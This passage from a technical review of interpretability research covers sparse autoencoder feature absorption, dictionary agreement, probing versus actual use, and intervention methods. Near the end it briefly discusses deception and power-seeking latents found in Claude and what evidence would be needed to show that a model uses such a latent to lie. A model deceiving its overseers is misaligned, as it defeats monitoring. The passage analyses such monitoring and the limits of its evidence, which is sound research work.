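On other S-words, only the parent latent is active, and the reconstruction is $w_1$, as it should be. On "short", the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

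$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

This is perfect whatever δ is. But the sparsity penalty on "short" falls as δ rises:

| δ | Parent latent on "short" | Penalty: sum of activations | Penalty: activations times direction lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

The last column uses the Claude study's form of the penalty. In both forms, the penalty is lowest when the parent latent does not activate on "short". A TopK dictionary has no such penalty, but its training creates a similar incentive, because at δ = 1 the word uses one active latent instead of two.

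Chanin and others showed that, within this family of dictionaries, absorption can lower the loss without worsening reconstruction. Because the result covers only this family, it doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary would absorb features.

They also found absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81 against a probe, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for the word itself did. When the team removed the latent for "short", the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing any other latent changed this difference by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared if they first removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from the latent for "short", so that latent was carrying the information about the first letter.

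Anyone who looked only at the passages that most activate the S latent would see only words starting with S and conclude that the latent worked. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35%, and was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. This rate is specific to first-letter spelling and depends on three thresholds the researchers set by hand.

Narrow dictionaries have the opposite fault, called hedging. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few active latents also mixes correlated features, while allowing too many mixes features in other ways. They concluded that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

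A merged latent can be accurate, however. The model itself may store two correlated features along a shared direction, in which case a dictionary that separates them would misrepresent the model.

The design of the autoencoder also affects which directions it learns. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) analyses a simple design in which each latent's template and direction are the same and there are no offsets. In this design, training pushes latents that are active together towards being perpendicular. Adding offsets allows them to keep overlapping. So the angles between a dictionary's latents may reflect the autoencoder's design as well as the model being studied.

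### Do different dictionaries agree?

Leask and others defined a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning no unit breaks down into smaller ones. To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one for the same model, a procedure called stitching. Adding all the latents that didn't closely resemble any in the smaller dictionary reduced its error by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. On this result alone, there could still be a single fixed set of features that the larger dictionary covers more fully.

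Their test of whether latents can be broken into simpler parts is a bigger problem for a fixed list of features. They took the directions of all 49,152 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary and trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, to rebuild them from 2,304 more basic directions. Using about four of these for each latent, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Many latents therefore look like combinations of more basic ones. Training can favour such combinations because one latent for "blue square" can have a smaller penalty than separate latents for "blue" and "square".

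But the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, and it decomposed only the latents' directions. Leask and others didn't test whether the model itself builds the concepts from those parts.

Dictionaries of the same width can also differ, because training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Leask and others trained two dictionaries with 3,072 latents from different seeds, and 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement, with only about 30% of features shared between seeds. The dictionaries with 94% agreement were small, which may explain part of the difference if small dictionaries contain mostly common features and these are easier to find again.

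Low agreement between runs doesn't have to mean the latents are wrong, because each run could be finding a different sample from a much larger set of real features. If two dictionaries of equal width overlap by 30%, the capture-recapture method ecologists use to count fish suggests that the total number of real features is at least about 3.3 times that width. This calculation assumes that every latent is a real feature, which is the point in dispute.

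Gerasimov and others (2026), whose study Shi and colleagues review, offer a different reply. They estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an independent run. The stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, though, the unstable latents lay in subspaces that reappeared across runs, which suggests that different runs find the same subspaces but divide them into different directions.

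This is good evidence that the runs agree on more than a comparison of single latents suggests, but weaker evidence that there is a correct list of features. If a subspace is real but the choice of axes within it is arbitrary, a latent described in one run may have no counterpart in the next, and researchers would do better to describe the subspace.

Some designs are meant to produce more stable latents, but researchers testing them have to check how the runs started. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that one family, archetypal dictionaries, appeared stable because every run started from the same point. When the runs started independently, the design had no advantage in their tests.

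### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may need more than one direction. Engels and others found that language models arrange the days of the week, the months and the years in circles. Shi and colleagues also cite Gurnee and others, who studied a model that counts characters in text using a curve on which nearby positions represent similar counts.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found similar manifolds (smooth shapes such as curves or surfaces) in Llama-3.1-8B for ages, temperatures and colours. When they gradually moved activations from the average for one day towards the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly, so these shapes seem to affect what the model does.

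A circle is compatible with straight directions, since it lies in a plane and two directions span a plane. But a dictionary can describe the same circle in more than one way. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Four latents can reconstruct every day exactly if one points each way along each of the two axes. Each axis needs two latents because latents can't be negative. Seven latents, one for each day, can also do it. If all directions have length 1, the sparsity penalty averages about 1.27 for the four axis latents and exactly 1 for the seven day latents, so training favours one latent per day if the dictionary has latents to spare. The list of seven then looks complete, although it doesn't show that the days form a circle.

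Bhalla and colleagues call it *capture* when a small, fixed group of latents describes the whole shape, and *tiling* when many latents each cover a small region. They found that real dictionaries do some of each, a mixture they call *dilution*. In dilution, several redundant latents are active at each point, some specific to a small region and others much less so. In tests on artificial data, capture was best with about four latents active at a time and got worse with fewer or more.

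They argue that this explains several disappointing results about dictionaries, including the finding that latents differ between seeds. In the circle example, rotating the four axis latents by 45 degrees keeps the reconstruction perfect and barely changes the penalty, but the highest cosine similarity between an old latent and a new one is only 0.71.

Steering with a single latent is also often ineffective or erratic. Strengthening the latent for Wednesday pushes the activation outwards, off the circle, instead of around it towards Thursday. Automated descriptions would be worse too, because a latent that covers part of a curve may make sense only alongside the others in its group.

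The argument fits the days of the week well, but it's less clear how much of the general problem it explains. Shi and colleagues report that in Bhalla and colleagues' comparisons, directions aligned only weakly overall but more strongly within individual concept shapes, which supports the argument. But the unstable latents that Gerasimov and others studied responded mainly to rare surface patterns, and there is no obvious reason for those to form curves. Bhalla and colleagues' theory also assumes that a network's activations are sums of such shapes, and they don't claim that this is always true.

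If they are right, the correct list would contain shapes as well as single directions. They tried to recover the shapes from existing dictionaries by looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. On artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes, and on a real model, the method found some shapes they had not already identified. But they consider the method unreliable on real dictionaries because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

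### When is there only one answer?

In statistics, hidden causes are identifiable if only one set of them could have produced the observed data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which they are not identifiable. Suppose an activation has two possible values, u and v, and each occurs half the time. Two explanations fit this data equally well. There could be two equally common concepts, one of which always produces u and the other always v. Or concept a could be present three quarters of the time and produce u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v.

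Both explanations predict that the values u and v each occur half the time, so no amount of data can distinguish them. But if each concept has its own value, v identifies the concept with certainty, whereas if concept a can produce either value, v is equally likely to have come from a or b. To get a unique answer, researchers have to assume something about the concepts or about how they produce activations.

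Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show that a strict version of the usual assumptions is enough to guarantee a single correct set of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K of M feature directions, each with a non-negative strength. They also assume that combinations of up to 2K directions never come close to cancelling out, and that the possible texts contain every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths.

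Under these conditions, any other dictionary with M latents and at most K active at a time has the same latents in a different order. A dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly must use at least K active latents on some text, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M latents in total. Peng and colleagues call the features in this unique dictionary atomic.

The assumption about combinations matters because "short" never occurs without "starts with S", which is why the absorption example had a whole range of perfect dictionaries. A separate version of the theory covers parent and child features and assumes that a child's strength can exceed its parent's. Absorption then no longer gives a perfect reconstruction, since the parent latent would sometimes have to be negative to compensate. This version guarantees only that the dictionary recovers *when* each feature is active, so the directions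 can still vary.

Real dictionaries have far fewer latents than M, so Peng and colleagues also prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, with the features in order from most to least common. A dictionary with m latents, well trained and with the right number active, recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where C is a constant. In words, a feature has to be common compared with all the features beyond the m-th put together. Widening the dictionary should therefore add rarer features while keeping the common ones.

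The guarantee is weak when there are many rare features. If frequency falls as 1/n², the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of the width. If it falls as 1/n, as Zipf's law suggests, and the model has three times as many features as the dictionary has latents, then the features beyond the m-th are together more common than the most common feature, so nothing is guaranteed even with C = 1. Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered far more than the theorem guarantees, so the true limit is probably less severe.

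They tested the theory on two models, one from Google and one based on Llama, that each turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in all five wider dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. The median for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds perpendicular directions of high variance, was 1% in the same comparison.

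The theory also predicts that a parent latent lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is wide enough. This happened with the latent for "starts with *a*" in the Google model. The table gives the share of cases on which it was active, for three of the two-letter beginnings it should cover:

| Latents in the dictionary | *ab-* | *ap-* | *as-* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
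| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle dictionary instead had latents that each combined "starts with *a*" with one of the longer beginnings. The two narrower dictionaries had 32 latents active per text and the widest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same number of active latents as the widest ones, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, and their theory predicts that the Claude dictionaries also allow too few. If so, the sparsity setting may partly explain the eleven latents for San Francisco.

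These results seriously challenge the view that latents have no stable identity. Peng and colleagues also argue that their theory can accommodate curves, since small groups of latents reproduced the shapes for dates and colours. But they haven't yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where most of the disputed research has been done. Agreement between dictionaries is also limited evidence that the latents are the model's own features, because dictionaries trained with the same objective can share errors such as absorption, which the objective consistently rewards.

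### Would we know a correct dictionary if we had one?

Convincing descriptions are not enough to identify a correct dictionary. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and others showed annotators the sentences that most activated a coordinate of the model's output. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions and only 14% of sets of random sentences. As Shi and colleagues point out, finding such a pattern doesn't distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction.

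Korznikov and colleagues used their partly random dictionaries as a similar control. In the automated interpretability test, a language model predicts from a latent's description which passages activate it. The controls scored 0.87 and fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The causal editing task was to change one fact about a subject without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The controls scored 0.73 and the trained dictionaries 0.72.

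These near-ties come mostly from the mildest control, in which each latent's direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

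The stricter controls did worse on most tests. With completely random directions or encoder templates, the dictionaries explained about 60% of the variance instead of 85%, and scored roughly 0.6 on editing. With random templates, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The exception was the test of whether a single latent tracks a named concept, where random and trained directions both scored 0.70 at one sparsity level. Most of the tests can therefore detect a dictionary with entirely random parts, but they can miss large errors in the latents' directions.

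Trained dictionaries clearly outperform random ones on one test, which uses the sentences about Mary and John. Makelov and others took a sentence and a version of it with different names, and tested whether editing a few latents could change GPT-2 small's behaviour in the same way as swapping in the other version's activation. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary with frozen random directions was markedly worse at this than trained ones. The test is demanding because it fixes in advance both the change in behaviour and the number of latents that may be edited to produce it. But it needs a task that researchers already understand well, and even a dictionary that passes may contain different features from the ones the model uses.

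David Chanin, who also led the absorption study, examined the tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. He scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. Scores on the most reliable test, which looks for named concepts in 113 datasets, varied by about 0.2%. Another test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the latents tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for the other categories still work. In one version, the average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries' scores would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to reliably show which was better.

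Chanin then trained four variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 versions of the tests reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. With some settings, scores on targeted probe perturbation and a test called spurious correlation removal fell the longer a dictionary trained.

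Chanin used artificial activations with known features to check whether the tests reward the right thing. The test for named concepts did tend to favour dictionaries closer to the true features, but its scores levelled off too early. On one version, almost every dictionary scored above 0.99, although the average similarity between their latents and the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He couldn't check automated interpretability or causal editing this way because they need real text or a real model. Those are two of the tests on which Korznikov and colleagues' controls came close to trained dictionaries.

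He also built a perfect dictionary for the 4,096 most common features, using their true directions and exact strengths. It was the only dictionary whose latents were all correct, but it scored below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries at the standard setting on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether removing a few latents makes a biased classifier less biased.

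## Why does finding information in a representation not show that the model uses it?

Even if a dictionary contained every feature of a model and nothing else, researchers wouldn't know which features affect the model's output. Activations can hold information that no later layer reads. A representation *encodes* information if someone can decode it from the activations, but the model *uses* that information only if, in normal operation, its output depends on the information in that representation. This distinction comes from older research on probes and also applies to sparse autoencoder latents.

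### A network with two inputs

Take a network that receives two unrelated numbers, a and b, copies both into its hidden layer, and outputs only a:

$$h_1 = a, \qquad h_2 = b, \qquad y = 1\cdot h_1 + 0\cdot h_2 = a$$

A probe on the hidden layer can read b perfectly, but changing b never changes the output.

This is easy to see here because $h_2$ has an output weight of zero. It is harder to see if the network mixes the two numbers:

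$$h_1 = a+b, \qquad h_2 = a-b, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{2}h_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_2 = a$$

Now both neurons vary with b and both affect the output, but b cancels out. A probe can still recover b as $\tfrac{1}{2}h_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}h_2$, so finding b in neurons that affect the output doesn't show that b affects it. Deleting a neuron would also be misleading. With $h_1$ set to zero, the output becomes (a − b)/2, which depends on b although the intact network's output doesn't.

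Real networks can contain information like b for several reasons. For example, it may be left over from the input, because whatever the input adds to the residual stream stays there until a layer writes a vector that cancels it.

The information may also be correlated with something the model does need. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may be recognising the word and inferring the category from it. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, faced a similar problem when looking for traces of the options a language model had not chosen. A probe could sometimes identify the unchosen option by elimination, using information about the chosen one.

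Finally, whether a model uses a piece of information depends on the output in question, since information that doesn't affect the next token may still be needed for a later one. Attention can make a token's activations available at later positions, and Sion cites research by Pal and others finding that some activations contain information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, a character's name may have no effect on the word that follows it but determine a pronoun a page later.

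### Did the probe find the information or learn the task?

Early critics of probes had a more basic worry, that an accurate probe might not show that the representation encodes the property. A probe is itself a trained classifier, and a powerful one can learn a task largely on its own.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of this goes on. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison they made a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Cat" might always be an adverb. There is no pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the tags word by word. They called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

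| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

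Control tasks also have a weakness. The probe must identify a word from its representation before it can look up the word's random tag, so high accuracy on random tags may be partly due to the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its prompt-based probe reached 74% on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested that it was the most selective.

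Voita and Titov proposed measuring how easily a probe learns a task by counting the bits needed to describe the labels using the probe. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) recounts a comparison in which accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but describing the labels took 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control.

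Researchers still use control tasks, which they adapt to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test this, the study shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

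### The information-theoretic objection

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and others questioned the preference for simple probes. As Sion summarises their view, a probe's performance estimates how much information is accessible, and a probe's simplicity alone doesn't justify drawing conclusions from it. If the aim is to measure information, a more accurate probe gives a better estimate, however complicated it is.

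Taken seriously, this makes the presence of information a very weak finding. Let S be a sentence, R the model's representation of it, and T a property such as the tense of the main verb. The mutual information I(T; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces one's uncertainty about T. The model computes R from S alone, so

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$$

and the two sides are equal if one can reconstruct the sentence from R. In that case the representation contains exactly as much information about tense as the raw text does, whatever the model has learned. In the same way, a list of a bank account's transactions contains the balance even if nobody has added it up.

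A good reason to prefer linear probes is that each layer can do only a limited amount of computation. Attention modules and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer could immediately pick up any property that a linear probe can read. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available to later layers, not that they use it. In the two-input network, for example, b is as easy to read as a.

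How accurately a probe can identify a property is also a poor guide to how much that property shapes the representation. In the speech model wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues' probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they conclude that these figures don't definitively show which matters more. They propose instead to predict the activations from a list of properties and measure how much worse the prediction gets without each one. This method compares the properties on the same scale and helps to separate correlated ones, but they acknowledge that it still can't show what role a property plays in the model's computation.

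### Properties that a task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which verb tense could not help them do the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied between answers. They trained one group of models on these pairs and another group of the same types on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for the tense of new sentences.

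The probes did about equally well after both kinds of training. For one recurrent network, accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training, where guessing would give 50%. Across four types of model, the largest gap was two percentage points. Results were similar when the probes predicted whether the subject or the object was singular or plural.

Most of this information came from the models' word embeddings, the vectors for individual words, which had already been trained on other text. When the team started from random embeddings instead, the tense probe's accuracy on one network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and the past-tense and mixed models again scored almost the same. A network that represents different words differently probably preserves some information about tense, whether or not its task requires it.

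They also made an artificial task in which the model had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units encoded less information about the *c* and did the main task about as well.

These models were small, and Ravichander and colleagues left transformers to future work. Even so, one clear case is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't imply use. These experiments can't show how often large language models encode information they never use.

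### Removing the information

Another way to test for use is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer trained to predict missing words. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w, one can remove that direction from an activation h with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

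In the mixed version of the two-input network, the probe for b reads the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction turns (a + b, a − b) into (a, a), and the output is still a. This test correctly shows that the network doesn't use b, which deleting a neuron failed to show. It works here because the directions for a and b are perpendicular. If they overlapped, as they do for features in superposition, removing b's direction could change the output even though the original network doesn't use b.

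One direction is rarely enough in a real model, since a new probe can often find the property along others. Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT originally predicted 94% of words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
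|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much performance fell after removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can detect a property that is unimportant for this task.

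The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is good. Removing the 45 classes lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, and when the team supplied the correct tags separately and retrained the output stage, accuracy recovered to 92.7%. The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which destroys nearly everything, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Supplying the correct labels brought accuracy back to only 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had removed a lot besides grammatical relations.

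The results also depend on the task. In the table, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the team hid those words, accuracy was about 58% before anything was removed. Removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. BERT may use phrase boundaries to some extent when it has to infer a word from its context.

A null result is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the point of the intervention. Barez and colleagues add that a model may hold the same information in several places or reach the same answer by another route, and that the removal may be incomplete. Removing information with repeated linear probes leaves behind anything that linear probes can't find.

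### The same debate in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar inference. In multivariate pattern analysis, they train classifiers to decode information from patterns of brain activity, much as interpretability researchers train probes. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls one assumption behind this work the decoder's dictum. The dictum holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence about what the pattern represents. The paper argues that the dictum is false but suggests ways to improve on it.

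*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out that the amount of information available in a signal depends on the decoding method. Averaging a brain scan over a large region can hide information that a classifier finds by combining many small parts of the region. To know which signals the brain itself uses, researchers have to consider how a receiver inside the brain might decode them, and in a neural network the receivers are the later layers.

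Sion gives an example from a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish, who recorded activity in the hippocampus of rats approaching a choice point in a maze. The position they decoded ran ahead of the rat, sometimes along one route and then along the other. The decoded positions alone don't show what the activity was for, or whether the rat was using it to compare its options. Researchers studying neural networks can find out more easily, because they can change any activation and run the same input again.

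### Why the problem carries over to latents

Sparse autoencoders have the same limitation as probes, even though they are not trained to find a chosen property. Their training loss does not include later layers or the model's output, so they learn latents by the same criteria for directions the model uses and directions it ignores.

In the two-input network, suppose a and b are each present on the same share of inputs, independently of each other, and that a has strength 1 and b has strength 3. Variance grows with the square of strength, so b accounts for 90% of the variance in the hidden layer. If a dictionary has room for only one latent and we ignore the sparsity penalty, training will produce a latent for b. The dictionary then explains 90% of the variance but contains nothing that affects the output. Gradient SAEs are meant to avoid this problem by taking influence on the output into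 account.

A latent's description doesn't show that the model uses the information the latent represents, because both the description and the usual test of it concern only when the latent is active. A latent for information the model never uses could still get a perfect score. For the latents they examine closely, Templeton and colleagues also check whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

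Most features are plausibly useful for something. A network in superposition has limited room, and every feature it stores interferes with others, so training should favour features that reduce the loss. The finding that smaller networks encoded less irrelevant information fits this argument. But the argument concerns a feature's average usefulness over all the training text. It doesn't show whether the model uses that feature in a particular answer, which is usually what someone monitoring a model wants to know.

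This matters most for latents that seem relevant to safety. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and bioweapons, but warned against reading too much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying differ. A deception latent might be active when Claude summarises a novel about a con artist, notices that a user is lying, or is itself lying, and the latent's description could be equally accurate in all three cases.

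The same caution applies to comparisons between models. Suppose a latent for confessing previous faults appears in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. Barez and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, and that the original may still have a representation that could produce such confessions.

### Six levels of claims about a feature

Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. They put successful probes near the lower end and say that claims near the upper end require an intervention. The other placements in the table follow from their definitions:

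| Level | Claim | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations | A probe that beats the baseline |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature to a stated accuracy | An accurate linear probe, or a latent that reliably detects a concept |
| 3. Identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction | A match with known directions in synthetic data; more weakly, agreement between dictionaries |
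| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation | Prediction loss with the reconstruction inserted |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | Amnesic probing, ablation and steering, together with evidence about the pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it | Correct predictions about new interventions |

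The gap between levels 1 and 2 explains why a failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. Shi and colleagues give the example of two independent features, each either 0 or 1, stored in a single number as $h = f_1 - f_2$. If both are rare, a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly, since a positive number means the first is present and a negative number the second. But the best linear probe explains only half of the variance in either one.

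Shi and colleagues say that passing one level does not guarantee passing those below it. Amnesic probing gives evidence of use without identifying a feature's direction, since it removed 585 directions to erase part of speech. Conversely, b in the two-input network can pass the first four levels and fail only at level 5. It passes the first three if a dictionary recovers both inputs. That dictionary also passes level 4, because replacing the hidden layer with its reconstruction leaves the output unchanged. Level 4 tests the whole dictionary, which can pass even if some of its latents do nothing.

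A well-described deception latent is at level 2 at best. To claim that a model uses that latent to lie, researchers would have to change the latent in cases where the model lies and show that the behaviour changes through the pathway they propose.

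## What do interventions on features show about their use?

The best-known evidence that a model uses its latents comes from experiments like the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, in which researchers clamp a latent, holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. Templeton and colleagues got a more precise result with a latent for addition, which activates on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that add only by calling another function. They showed Claude a program with a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the function's output for 1 and 2. Claude normally answers 2, but with the addition latent clamped at five times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

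When the latent for errors in code was set to three times its maximum, Claude predicted an error message for correct code. When it was set to minus five times its maximum, Claude was given code with a misspelt variable and predicted the result the program would have produced without the mistake. After a small addition to the prompt, Claude also rewrote the code with the spelling corrected, though this depended on the details of the prompt.

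Templeton and colleagues call such results "compelling evidence" that their descriptions match how the model uses the latents. Their argument is good because they wrote each description from texts where the latent was active, then tested it on texts where the latent was inactive. The description "addition" predicts one specific wrong answer, 3, and it is hard to see how a direction unrelated to addition would produce that answer.

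So the later layers respond to this direction as the description predicts. This doesn't show that Claude relies on the latent when it adds numbers without intervention, but Templeton and colleagues have some other evidence that it does. When Claude ran code with an addition function, the latent was among the ten with the strongest attributions, which are estimates of each latent's contribution to the output. The clamps, however, used values that the latents never normally take, since five times the maximum is above their normal range and the encoder's ReLU rules out negative values.

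### Two small networks

Suppose a network computes

$$y = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - 10)$$

and b is always between 0 and 1 on real inputs. The second term is then always zero, so the network never uses b. But forcing b to 20 raises the output by 10. A researcher who tried only that value would conclude that b matters. One who tried a range of values would find no effect up to 10, which is already ten times b's maximum.

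The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a network computes

$$y = \max(h_1, h_2)$$

and both hidden numbers are equal to the same positive input a. Setting $h_1$ to zero leaves the output at a, and so does setting $h_2$ to zero. Testing them one at a time suggests that neither matters, although the output falls to zero if both are removed. Whether the network "uses" $h_1$ here is partly a matter of definition, because it reads $h_1$ on every input but can do without it. Raising $h_1$ above a does change the output, so a researcher who tried changes in both directions would notice the connection.

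The same function can be written as

$$y = h_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$$

In this form, the second term is normally zero. If someone removes $h_1$, the second term rises to $a$ and replaces exactly what was lost. Language models can do something similar, called self-repair. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a study by McGrath and others in which removing a component activated later components that are normally dormant. GPT-2 small, for example, has "backup" attention heads that behave somewhat like the heads that normally supply the answer in the Mary and John sentences.

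Because of self-repair, a latent can contribute to an answer even if removing it has little effect. Researchers can partly correct for this by holding later components at their original values when they remove the latent. In the example, holding the second term at zero while removing $h_1$ lowers the output from a to zero, which reveals the contribution of $h_1$.

### Dormant pathways

An intervention can also mislead when the value researchers insert is a normal one. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, save an activation, and insert it while the model processes another input. They can also copy only the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1. Patching from input A into input B then gives

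$$\tilde{h}_B = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v$$

If the output changes as though input B had some property of input A, it is tempting to conclude that v represents that property.

Makelov and colleagues showed with a small network why this can be wrong. The network turns a number x into three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The input x affects the output only through $h_3$. $h_1$ varies with x but has no connection to the output, while $h_2$ is connected to the output but is zero for every input. Patching the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from x = 5 into x = 3 changes the hidden numbers from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 5, as it would be if x were 5. Yet copying the full values of $h_1$, $h_2$ or both from x = 5 leaves the output at 3.

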